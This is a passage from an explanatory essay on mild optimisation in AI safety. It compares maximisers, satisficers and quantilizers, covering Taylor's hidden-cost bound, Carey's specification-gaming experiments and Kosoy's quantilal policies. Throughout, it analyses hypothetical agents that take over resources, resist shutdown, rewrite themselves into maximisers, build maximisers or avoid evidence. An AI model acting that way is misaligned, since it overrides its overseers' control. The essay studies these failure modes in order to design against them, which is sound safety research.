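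If every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses a little more energy, an agent that always prefers the better plan has a reason to use all the energy it can get. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips has the same problem. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, classifies such cases as "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an AI diverts most resources into infrastructure for its goal, however small the goal is.

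The argument assumes that more resources keep making success more likely, which can be false when acquiring them is dangerous. A commenter on a 2011 post about satisficers suggested that a satisficer might make modest requests of humans instead of trying to take over the world, since a takeover would provoke opposition and might fail. To illustrate when this works, suppose an agent can bargain for 12 paperclips with certainty, or attempt a takeover that yields 100 paperclips with probability 0.3 and none otherwise.

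| Rule | Value of bargaining | Value of takeover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 12 | 30 | Takeover |
| Capped maximiser, cap of 10 | 10 | 3 | Bargaining |
| Random satisficer, threshold of 10 | 12 | 30 | Either, with equal probability |

The cap makes the agent lose interest in the larger prize, so it bargains. The random satisficer instead averages the outcomes' uncapped utilities and compares the average with its threshold, so a small chance of an enormous prize can make a plan acceptable. In another reader's extreme example, a satisficer with a target of 9 accepts one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A capped maximiser would much rather have 9 paperclips for certain.

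A capped maximiser maximises E[min(*U*, *c*)], where E is the expected value and *c* is the cap, while a satisficer requires E[*U*] ≥ *c*. A cap protects against reckless bids for power but not cautious ones. For example, if the agent in the table had a 95% chance of success by bargaining and a 99.9% chance by first taking control of the factory, it would take control despite the cap.

### Choosing at random among the acceptable options

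The table below applies Turner and Tadepalli's definition to Pac-Man with a threshold of 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance of the ghost | Chance of a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the six goals strictly favour survival, none favours death, and the other four are ties, under which this satisficer is just as likely to die as to live. A caption in Turner and Tadepalli's paper gives the share that strictly favours survival as two-thirds for all the rules it illustrates, but the paper's own figures for the satisficer show one-third. The theorem still holds, because it requires at least twice as many survival goals as death goals, and two is at least twice zero. But the error makes the satisficer's tendency to favour survival look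 closer to the maximiser's than it is.

Changing the threshold changes the pattern.

| Threshold | Goals favouring survival | Ties | Goals favouring death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

With a threshold of 7, the agent accepts only the outcome worth 10 and behaves exactly like a maximiser. With a threshold of 0, it accepts everything and picks at random. The average chance of survival stays at 2/3, as it must for any utility-only rule that always picks something. If the threshold is above 10, no option is acceptable, so the definition gives each one a probability of 0 and doesn't specify what the agent does instead. A designer would have to specify this, for example by having the agent stop and ask for help.

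Ties matter less when there are more outcomes. Suppose an agent can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes with certainty, only one of which is shutdown, and 100 of them reach its threshold. If shutdown is among the 100, the agent chooses it 1% of the time. If it isn't, the agent never chooses it. Averaged over the orbit, the chance of shutdown is 0.1%, the same as for a maximiser. An agent that finds shutdown acceptable may therefore still be very unlikely to choose it.

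The result also depends on how the list divides up the options. In the coffee example, the satisficer chose the café, the canteen and the vending machine with probability 1/3 each. If the list had separate entries for reaching the canteen by the stairs and by the lift, the canteen's probability would rise to 1/2, although nothing in the building had changed. Plans that begin by gathering resources may have many variations, because resources can serve many purposes. Listing every variation separately would make a random satisficer more likely to pick a plan that begins this way.

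In his 1978 lecture, Simon quoted Gary Becker's 1962 argument that people's tendency to buy less of a good when its price rises is "largely independent of the decision rule" they follow. A shopper who chose at random among all the baskets he could afford would, on average, buy less bread after its price rose, because fewer of the affordable baskets would contain much of it. Simon concluded that downward-sloping demand curves are poor evidence that people maximise. By the same reasoning, we could not infer which decision rule an AI was following from the fact that it kept its options open.

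### Turning into a maximiser

All of this assumes that the agent keeps its choice rule. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might not. His example has a utility equal to the number of paperclips and a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong's argument starts from an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is

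E(*U* | an agent maximises *U*) ≥ E(*U* | an agent satisfices *U*)

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while an equally capable satisficer sometimes takes another. The maximiser is therefore at least as good for *U*, except in special cases, such as when others punish an agent for being a maximiser. A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for reaching its target could either carry it out or turn itself into a maximiser that would do the work. Turning into a maximiser may be much simpler for an agent that already knows how to improve itself. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed rules to prevent this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

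The inequality supports a weaker claim than the title's. It implies that if remaining a satisficer would reach the target, becoming a maximiser would too. Both options are then acceptable, and the satisficer's rule favours neither. Armstrong's further step relies on the agent preferring simple routes, which a plain satisficer does not. An agent needs to change only if its present rule falls short of the target.

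A reader posting as BruceyB supplied a case of this kind. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected total is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

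which is below 9. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So before the coin toss, rewriting herself as a maximiser reaches the target and staying as she is does not.

Sally's difficulty comes from applying the target again at each step. She needs 10 paperclips if she wins to make up for getting only 8 if she loses, but once she has won, she will see no reason to choose more than 9. Choosing at random between the two prizes would not solve this, because she would average 9.5 after winning and 8.75 overall, which is still too low.

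The example shows that a satisficer can have a reason to rewrite itself, but only within narrow limits. If Sally takes the first acceptable prize, she has a reason to change only when her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9, because she can meet a lower target as she is and even a maximiser would miss a higher one. She also doesn't need to become a maximiser in general. Raising her threshold to 10 if she wins the toss would work just as well, as would an instruction to refuse the first prize.

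Another reader pointed out that some agents would not need to rewrite anything. An agent that chooses a complete strategy before the toss and sticks to it can choose a strategy of refusing the first prize. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless, because it keeps to the strategy that looked best at the start even after learning more. Armstrong accepted the point but concluded that in many situations such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the target. Another commenter noted that when several strategies reach it, the agent can still choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule.

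### When the target is already met

Readers also objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to rewrite itself. One reply was that agents would often be below their threshold, since a satisficer that was always above it would never need to act. But an agent below its threshold can also pick better actions. If only the best available action is acceptable, a satisficer will take it without rewriting itself. Sally needs to rewrite herself because she can't count on her own later choices, and a satisficer that could bind itself to a plan would not have this reason.

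Armstrong said that he had tried to design an agent that must stay above its threshold permanently, which might seem safer, but could not get it to work. Once the agent's expected utility was high enough, new information could only put that at risk, so the agent would blind itself or switch itself off. It would do this as soon as its estimate was high enough, whether or not the paperclips ever appeared.

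A longer dispute concerned the definition of a satisficer. One reader objected that Armstrong had given it a maximiser's utility function and then added contentment as a separate constraint. The reader compared this to defining an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but obeys the law, and who can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes. Such a man would be tempted to do so. The reader proposed building satisfaction into the utility function, so that it rises with the expected number of paperclips until it levels off at 9. Armstrong replied that this agent was a maximiser with a bounded utility function. They eventually agreed that Armstrong's satisficer tends to become a maximiser and that the reader's is one from the start.

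The problem is less serious than the agreement suggests. The reader's function caps the *expected* number of paperclips, so every plan with an expected number of 9 or more is equally good. Once a plan reaches that threshold, the agent has no reason to go from 95% to 99.9% certainty, and it is indifferent between maximising paperclips and leaving things alone. The pink-car agent's cap applies to each outcome instead, so a little more certainty always helps.

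Several thresholds might constrain an agent more than one would. Simon allowed for several, with the example of someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige without a common scale. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader argued that an agent that had to produce enough of many different things would find it hard to neglect what people care about. Armstrong answered that two targets can be reduced to one, by measuring how far each utility exceeds its own target and requiring the smaller of the two margins to be positive on average. This combined target is stricter than the original two. If a coin toss gives margins of 3 and −1 or of −1 and 3, both average 1, so the agent meets both targets, but the smaller margin is always −1. Armstrong's main point still holds, because such an agent would find it acceptable to replace itself with something that maximises the smaller margin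 whenever this met the combined target.

### Building a maximiser

A satisficer that can't alter its own code could still build a maximiser. One commenter, who had written about the problem in 2009, considered this a more serious danger than a satisficer altering its own code. An easy way to get enough of something is to make an assistant that gathers as much of it as possible, and the assistant may carry on after its maker has enough. Another commenter added that the assistant could be dangerous without maximising anything. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could cause a disaster by following a fixed routine.

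*Mild optimization* calls a choice rule reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it can approve of continuing to follow it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject rules of a different kind. It classes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer may be as willing to build a maximiser as another satisficer. Sally's case suggests that even consistency can fail when an agent applies its threshold one step at a time.

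A ban on building optimisers would be hard to write, because even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a particular state. *Mild optimization* uses the thermostat to show how easily an agent can add optimisation to its surroundings without building a complete new agent. Optimisation can also enter the agent's own reasoning. At many points in a calculation, taking the highest-ranked result is as easy as taking a random good one, and a program that takes the highest-ranked result at enough of these points could optimise hard even if it made its final choice by satisficing.

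The chance that a random satisficer builds a maximiser depends on what share of its acceptable plans involve building one. If that share were 5%, for example, the risk in a single decision would be 5%, but the chance of building at least one maximiser over twenty independent decisions would be about 64%. Building one is also hard to undo, because a maximiser will usually resist being turned back into a satisficer if that would lower its expected utility. A rule that merely permits building a maximiser can therefore become a serious problem in a machine that makes many decisions, even if the machine never prefers to build one.

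### Everything the threshold permits

In 2015 Armstrong changed his diagnosis and now thought the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The rule does not require a satisficer to do only the minimum needed to reach its target, although people imagine that it will.

His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5, which it can get by waiting a minute and then pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It would be just as acceptable for the agent to spend the minute becoming a paperclip maximiser, since a paperclip maximiser would press the button too. The agent could even become a maximiser of some unrelated quantity *v*. If maximising *v* gave it a reason not to press the button, minimising *v* would generally give it a reason to press it, so one of the two is likely to be acceptable. It could also send out a machine to turn the universe into cream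 cheese, as long as somebody pressed the button on time.

Penalising effort in the agent's utility function would deter a maximiser from elaborate schemes, since it would then get its paperclip in the way that takes the least effort. The penalty helps much less with a satisficer, because it only matters if it pushes a plan below the threshold. With a low threshold and plenty of resources, many wasteful plans would still pass.

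Simon's sequential satisficers have this problem to a lesser degree. They stop at the first option that is good enough because further thinking takes time and effort, and the first acceptable option a person thinks of is usually an ordinary one. A threshold alone will not give a machine similar habits, so its designers have to specify them, through the order in which it searches or a direct preference for small effects.

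### Adding an upper limit

Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, looked at agents that want their expected utility to be neither too low nor too high. An ordinary satisficer accepts any plan with high enough expected utility, so if it accepts any plan at all, it also accepts the one a maximiser would choose. With an upper limit, the agent may reject the maximiser's choice because its expected utility is too high.

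In Armstrong's example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random with equal probability, will become unavailable, and the agent will choose between the other two. A maximiser would get 5 if the action worth 10 were removed and 10 otherwise, for an average of about 8.3. That is above the agent's target range, so the agent has a reason not to become a maximiser.

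An agent that doesn't randomise can settle the three possible choices in advance in eight ways, and only two of them have an average in the target range. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. The other reverses all three choices. Both average exactly 5, and both are cyclic, like the preferences of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. No utility function can rank the three actions in a cycle, so an expected-utility maximiser could not follow either policy out of strict preference.

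The agent does not have to adopt one of these odd policies. It can wait to see which action disappears, take the 5 if it is still available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. This also averages 5, so the agent has no need to rewrite itself. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, and 4 does not meet the target, waiting can leave the agent with only 0 and 4, and choosing randomly between them would not meet the target either. An agent that could rewrite itself beforehand would want to commit to a circular policy, which again averages 5 over the three cases. So an agent that avoids becoming a maximiser may still change itself in other ways.

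An upper limit on expected utility doesn't exclude extreme plans either, because an agent can choose at random between an extreme plan and one with lower utility. If seizing every available resource would yield 10 and doing nothing would yield 0, tossing a coin between the two has an expected utility of 5. The agent would stay within its limits on average but attempt the seizure half the time. Armstrong identified this as the design's weakness.

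It may also avoid information. In Armstrong's example, an agent wants to keep its confidence in some claim between 40% and 60%. Watching a video recording that settles the matter would push its confidence towards 0% or 100%, so it doesn't watch. An agent that managed its expected utility in this way could satisfy its rule by avoiding evidence that its plan had failed.

One reader asked whether such an agent would still gather resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong answered that it might, but that nothing required it to. If the target range for expected utility is 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90% chance of utility 1 and a 10% chance of utility 0 fully meets it, and small doubts about sensors or calculations change the estimate only slightly. If the range instead applied to the utility of the final outcome, the agent would maximise the probability of landing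 in it, so every small gain in certainty would be worth pursuing.

The upper limit does not weaken the separate argument from counting goals, because an agent that checks only whether an option's expected utility falls between two limits is still choosing by expected utility alone.

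## Quantilizing: picking at random from the top fraction

A random satisficer gives every acceptable plan the same chance, however strange. A quantilizer also picks at random among good plans, but its base distribution can make an ordinary plan thousands of times as likely as a strange one. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on the rule appeared in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. MIRI presents quantilizing as a way to make the idea of satisficing precise.

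### How the rule works

A designer chooses a base distribution and a fraction *q*, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent then follows four steps:

1. It ranks the options by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the options' base probabilities until the total reaches *q*.
3. It discards everything below that point.
4. It divides the remaining base probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1, and picks an option with these probabilities.

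If the option at the cut-off has more base probability than the agent needs to reach *q*, the agent counts only the part it needs. If several options tie at the cut-off, Taylor's definition breaks the tie arbitrarily, while Turner and Tadepalli divide the remaining probability among the tied options in proportion to their base probabilities.

In the earlier example, the coffee robot's quantilizer had a uniform base distribution. Suppose its designers instead base the distribution on what human assistants do when asked to fetch coffee. They find that 10% go to the café, 30% go to the canteen, 50% go to the vending machine and 10% stay put. The four plans still have expected utilities of 8, 7, 6 and 0.

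| *q* | Café | Canteen | Vending machine | Stay put | Average expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

With *q* = 1, the robot copies the assistants. With *q* at 0.1 or below, it always goes to the café, as a maximiser would, but it still chooses only among the plans in its base. If no assistant would ever break into the café at night, that plan has a base probability of 0, and the robot will not choose it at any value of *q*, even if it would get the best coffee.

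A quantilizer's threshold is a position in the ranking rather than a level of expected utility like a satisficer's, so it always has something to choose, even when every option is poor. It also ignores the size of the gaps between options. If a trip to the café were worth 8,000 instead of 8, the probabilities in the table would be the same.

### The bound on hidden costs

Taylor's main safety result concerns harm that the utility function leaves out. Let *C*(*a*) be the amount of this harm from option *a*, which is never negative. For example, it could be how much worse *a* is than doing nothing, by the designers' true values, or 0 if *a* is no worse. Let *P*(*a*) be the option's base probability and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it.

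The agent either discards an option or divides at most its whole base probability by *q*. So for every option

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by *C*(*a*) and adding up over all options gives

expected cost under *Q* ≤ (expected cost under *P*)/*q*

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of the base, and one with *q* = 0.01 has at most 100 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always picks the highest-ranked option, even if that option is a disaster that the base would produce once in a million tries.

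Taylor also proved that the quantilizer's expected utility is at least as high as that of any rule whose expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's for every possible cost function.

The proof begins with a rule that picks some option more than 1/*q* times as often as the base does. If only that option is costly, the rule breaks the guarantee. So any rule that keeps the guarantee must cap the probability of each option *a* at *P*(*a*)/*q*. Expected utility is highest under these caps when the best option gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. With *q* = 0.5, the coffee robot's caps are 20% for the café, 60% for the canteen and 100% for the vending machine. Filling them in order leaves 20% for the vending machine, as in the second row of the table.

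The theorem covers every possible cost function and assumes nothing about the hidden costs beyond their average under the base, so a quantilizer keeps the options at the very top of the ranking. Designers who know something about where the harm lies may be able to do better. If they expect the worst errors at the very top, for example, they could discard the top few options as well as the bottom ones. Guarding against every possible cost function can also be hard to compute. A weaker version would guard only against costs that a learning program could represent, and developers could then train the agent and an adversary against each other.

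The bound also helps in choosing *q*. If the base has an expected hidden cost of at most *k*, a quantilizer's true expected value is at least

(its average expected utility) − *k*/*q*

For the coffee robot with *k* = 0.3, this guarantee is 5.6 at *q* = 1, 6.4 at *q* = 0.5, 6.0 at *q* = 0.2 and 5.0 at *q* = 0.1. A moderate *q* gives the best guarantee here because the canteen is common in the base and better than average. If only harmful plans score well, no value of *q* will help, and the designers need a better goal.

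### What the base contributes

MIRI suggests a base in which each action's probability reflects how likely a human is to take it. In one of MIRI's examples, designers ask a system to reduce cancer rates. One high-scoring plan is to make people die of other diseases first. Hardly any human would propose this, so the base gives it a tiny probability.

The same reasoning applies to power-seeking. Suppose plans to seize resources or resist shutdown have a combined base probability of one in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most one in ten thousand, even if they rank highest.

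The protection weakens as *q* shrinks. The limit is one in a hundred when *q* is one in ten thousand, and there is no limit when *q* is one in a million, because the agent could pick a power-seeking plan every time. Ambitious tasks may need a *q* even smaller than that. If only one human plan in ten million would cure a disease, a quantilizer is unlikely to find the cure unless *q* is close to one in ten million. At that value, the limit no longer excludes plans that are ten times as common in the base and may score just as well.

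Operators can also weaken the protection without changing *q*, by redrawing until they get a useful plan. Suppose one base plan in a thousand is useful, and all the useful plans, including the power-seeking ones, are in the top 1%. With *q* = 0.01, nine draws in ten are then useless, and redrawing until a plan is useful raises the chance of a power-seeking plan tenfold, from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. Power-seeking plans must therefore be rare among the base's useful plans as well as among all its plans.

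A human-like base also helps with the problem that a satisficer might build a maximiser. MIRI points out that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base, it remains unlikely under the quantilizer, even when the maximiser would get excellent results. But this depends on whose behaviour the base describes. Programmers often write optimising software, so a base modelled on them might give much more weight to building a maximiser than one modelled on office assistants.

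Now suppose the base is uniform over 1,000 outcomes, of which 999 require the agent to keep running. The base already gives survival a probability of 99.9%. Dividing that by *q* gives a number of at least 0.999, so the bound provides no useful limit on how often the agent avoids shutdown. It does limit the opposite: with *q* = 0.01, the agent accepts shutdown at most 10% of the time, whatever its goal. The bound restrains whatever is rare in the base, and under a uniform base over outcomes the rare event is shutdown. (A base that is uniform over actions can behave quite differently.)

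*Quantilization*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One reason for caution is that the designer needs a safe base distribution, which may be hard to learn from human behaviour.

### Uniform and lopsided bases in Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man scene, a uniform base gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3. With *q* = 2/3, the agent keeps the best two and picks each with probability 1/2. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses the same way when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, so the quantilizer also has two survival goals and four ties.

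Whether the satisficer and the quantilizer match depends on the utilities. If these were 10, 9 and 8, the satisficer would accept all three outcomes, while the quantilizer would still discard the worst.

When *q* is below 2/3, the agent's top choice gets more than half the probability, so four goals favour survival and two favour death, as they do for a maximiser. When *q* is above 2/3, every outcome gets less than half, so all six goals favour survival.

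With an uneven base, the agent's choice depends on more than expected utilities, so the theorem about most goals no longer applies. Swapping a common outcome with a rare one, as the proof requires, would change the base. Suppose the base gives the ghost a probability of 0.8 and each fruit 0.1. With *q* = 0.5, the agent behaves as follows:

- If the ghost ranks first, the agent always picks it.
- If the ghost ranks second, the agent picks it 80% of the time, because the better fruit accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5.
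- If the ghost ranks last, the agent still picks it 60% of the time.

All six goals now favour death. A quantilizer can therefore reverse the usual tendency if its base is weighted strongly enough the other way. But if *q* falls to 0.1 with the same base, one fruit is enough to fill the whole top fraction. The agent then always takes the outcome it ranks first, so the base no longer affects its choice, and four of the six goals favour survival again.

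Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to uneven bases in which every option in the larger set is at least as probable as every option in the smaller set. In Pac-Man, each fruit would have to be at least as likely as the ghost. Checking all six orders confirms the conjecture in this case. If the ghost gets more than half the probability when it ranks first, then either fruit does too when it ranks first, so there are at least four survival goals and at most two death goals.

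Even if the conjecture is true in general, it doesn't apply to the base distributions that people propose for safety, because those make power-seeking options less likely than harmless ones, which violates the conjecture's condition.

### When hidden effects can be good

Taylor's bound treats hidden effects only as harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens if an option can also be better than its score suggests. Carey uses "specification gaming" to mean scoring highly on the stated goal while failing to do what the designers want.

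In Carey's model, an option's true value is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations. Carey assumes that these demonstrations have an average implicit reward of at least −*k*, because teachers should show in their own behaviour anything they leave out of their instructions.

Carey compares the true value that each rule achieves in the worst case. The best rule depends on how positive or negative the implicit reward can be.

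| Limit on the implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *c* | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average explicit reward − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*c* | Maximising or imitating | Highest explicit reward − *c*, or the base's average explicit reward − *k* |
| No limit either way | Imitating | The base's average explicit reward − *k* |

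When *c* = 0, the first row is Taylor's original case, in which options can be much worse than they look but never better. Maximising is dangerous here because the top option might do enormous hidden harm, and *k*/*q* grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

In the second row, the hidden harm of any option is at most *c*. If *c* is 1, the coffee robot can guarantee 8 − 1 = 7 by always going to the café, compared with 5.9 − 0.3 = 5.6 by copying the assistants. If *c* is 5, maximising guarantees only 3, so imitation is better. A quantilizer that discards some options can never guarantee more than the better of maximising and imitating. In the worst case, the discarded options contain all the hidden benefits and the remaining ones all have the full hidden harm. The quantilizer then loses as much as the maximiser would, and its average explicit reward is no higher.

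If hidden costs and benefits have no limits, any departure from the demonstrations can be disastrous. Suppose a demonstrator takes each of two actions half the time. One has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other a hidden benefit of 1,000, so they cancel out on average. If the harmful action has a slightly higher explicit reward, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always takes it and loses 1,000. Taylor's bound still holds, because it allows twice the base's expected cost, which is 500 when the benefits are ignored. But that is a weak guarantee for an agent that was supposed to improve on a demonstrator whose hidden costs and benefits average to zero.

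Taylor had raised a similar concern about butterfly effects. Most ordinary actions may have large long-run consequences, good or bad, that nobody notices because they roughly balance. A powerful agent might preserve the bad ones while losing the good ones.

The analysis also applies to a common compromise, maximising a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. Such an agent still tends to settle on one action. With a continuous range of actions, any single action has a base probability of 0, so the hidden harm it does can be unlimited.

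In *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post, Carey considered which assumptions are realistic. For a fully general, autonomous agent, the post favours the third row, because such an agent's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms. Only imitation would then be safe in theory. For a narrower task, quantilizing might work under four conditions:

- Doing slightly better than a human is enough.
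- Everything important is in either the stated goal or the demonstrations.
- The agent does not make large unseen benefits rarer.
- Better-scoring actions are enough of an improvement to justify departing from imitation.

Carey thought it an open question whether any important task met these conditions. The discussion below the post gives the example of hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above a certain level. This works if only a limited amount of the performance in the whole group of teachers is fake. If every teacher is already coaching pupils for the test as hard as possible, choosing from the top of the group may not find a good one.

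### Carey's experiments

Carey adapted three standard computer games so that the explicit reward differed from the true aim. In all three, a conventional learning program trained to maximise the explicit reward learned to exploit it.

| Game | Explicit reward | True aim | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being further to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
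| Hopper | Leaning forward | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The game's score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The base came from people playing the games. Carey recorded 901 runs of Mountain Car, collected 3,835 of Hopper with a student volunteer's help, and took 380 games of Video Pinball from an existing dataset. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. The imitator was a network trained on all the runs.

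The quantilizers achieved a better true result than the maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger fractions hardly improved on the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilizing outperforms the baselines is not true of imitation in those two games.

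Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, since trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Yet the best results came in Hopper, where the theorem offers no guarantee. Carey says practice might differ from theory because the quantilizers had only a sample of runs from the base, and because the networks reproduced the top fraction only approximately. The small samples may also have mattered, since an eighth of the Video Pinball data, for example, is fewer than 50 games, which is not much to train a network on.

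These experiments are evidence about the first worry, that a strong optimiser will exploit errors in its goal. They have little bearing on power-seeking, because none of the games includes resources for the agent to acquire or a shutdown for it to resist.

### Repeated choices

The factor of 1/*q* applies to a single decision, so an agent that quantilizes separately at every step can depart much further from its base. With *q* = 0.1, each choice can be up to 10 times as likely as under the base, and a sequence of ten choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the base would produce a harmful sequence once in ten billion tries, the bound allows the agent to produce it every time.

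A game with two rounds shows how the difference arises. In each round the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base is uniform. The agent can use *q* = 1/8 in two ways:

- If it quantilizes each round separately, both numbers are above 0.875. The base would produce such a pair once in 64 tries, so these pairs become 64 times as likely.
- If it quantilizes the pair as one decision, it picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Pairs with both numbers above 0.875 are among these, but they become only 8 times as likely.

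If the hidden harm comes entirely from pairs in which both numbers are very high, the first method has 8 times the expected harm of the second. It also scores higher on average, about 1.88 against 1.67.

The extra factor disappears if each round has its own hidden harm and the total is the sum. Quantilizing each round separately then keeps the total within 1/*q* times the base's total. But some harms come from a combination of choices that are harmless individually.

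Taylor gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with each equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and runs the result as a program after a million minutes. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the result is a catastrophe. An AI certain to make those trades would make each one only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so adding up costs trade by trade would give at most twice the usual risk. The whole sequence, however, would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. An agent that quantilized each trade independently would have no particular reason to produce that sequence. The example shows that the assumption of additive costs can fail badly, even if quantilizing each trade separately is often harmless in practice.

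A safer method is to treat a complete policy as one option and quantilize once. The overall factor is then 1/*q*, however many steps the policy has. To keep the overall factor at 10 across ten separate choices, an agent would need a *q* of about 0.79 for each choice, which is barely selective.

There may be far too many policies to rank. For finite Markov decision processes, Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can find a quantilal policy exactly without ranking them all. It can do so in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Kosoy had earlier shown this for approximations of any desired accuracy.

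Kosoy's version begins with a reference policy, such as a human's usual behaviour, in place of a base distribution. Every state may have a hidden penalty, and like rewards, penalties count for less the later they come. The agent compares the share of its time that it would spend in each state with the share under the reference policy, again giving less weight to later steps. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

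average reward − *η* × (the largest ratio between the two shares in any state)

Here *η* is the largest average penalty the designers think the reference policy incurs, and the ratio plays the role of 1/*q*. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.01% of its time in a server room. A policy that spent 1% of its time there would have a ratio of at least 100. With *η* = 0.05, it would have to earn at least 5 more units of average reward to be worth considering.

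With the usual discounting, the resulting policy can choose actions based only on the current state, although the choice may have to be random. In general it no longer amounts to sampling from a top fraction, because the agent has to pass through some states to reach others and so cannot divide its time among them freely.

Kosoy's method still assumes that penalties add up from state to state. It could handle the share trader only if each state contained the full record of past trades, and a million trades have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records. The method runs in polynomial time, but that doesn't make it practical for a problem this large. It also requires the designers to know the environment's states and transition probabilities in advance.

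### Taking the best of several draws

A simpler way to limit optimisation is to draw *k* options from the base and take the best. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers this rule when the draws are uniform. With two draws in the Pac-Man scene, the agent gets its favourite outcome with probability 5/9, the second best with probability 3/9 and the worst with probability 1/9. It favours survival under four of the six goals, as a maximiser does.

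With a non-uniform base, best-of-*k* also has a safety bound. The agent can only pick an option it has drawn, and the chance of drawing an option at least once in *k* draws is at most *k* times its base probability. Drawing 100 options therefore gives the same guarantee as quantilizing with *q* = 0.01.

The quantilizer makes everything in the top 1% exactly 100 times as likely as under the base distribution and excludes the rest. When there are many options, best-of-100 makes those at the very top almost 100 times as likely, but those at the edge of the top 1% only about 37 times as likely. About 37% of the time, none of its 100 draws falls in the top 1%, so it picks something outside that group. By the optimality theorem, best-of-100 can't have a higher expected utility than the quantilizer, and it typically has a lower one. But best-of-100 gives no extra protection against a disaster at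 the very top of the ranking.

Best-of-*k* is convenient because a developer needs only a way to draw options and score them, and does not have to calculate base probabilities. A sampled quantilizer that draws 1,000 options, ranks them and picks one of the top ten at random has the same advantage. It also keeps exactly the limit that no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as its base probability, because an option is expected to appear 1,000 times its base probability, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. Both methods must score many options when good ones are rare. A sampled quantilizer with *q* at one in a million would have to score at least a million options for each decision.

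### Is a quantilizer a maximiser in disguise?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximiser whose output cannot exceed log₂(1/*q*) bits. This limit is about 6.6 bits for *q* = 0.01 and about 20 bits for *q* = 0.000001. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found that unsatisfactory, so the critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

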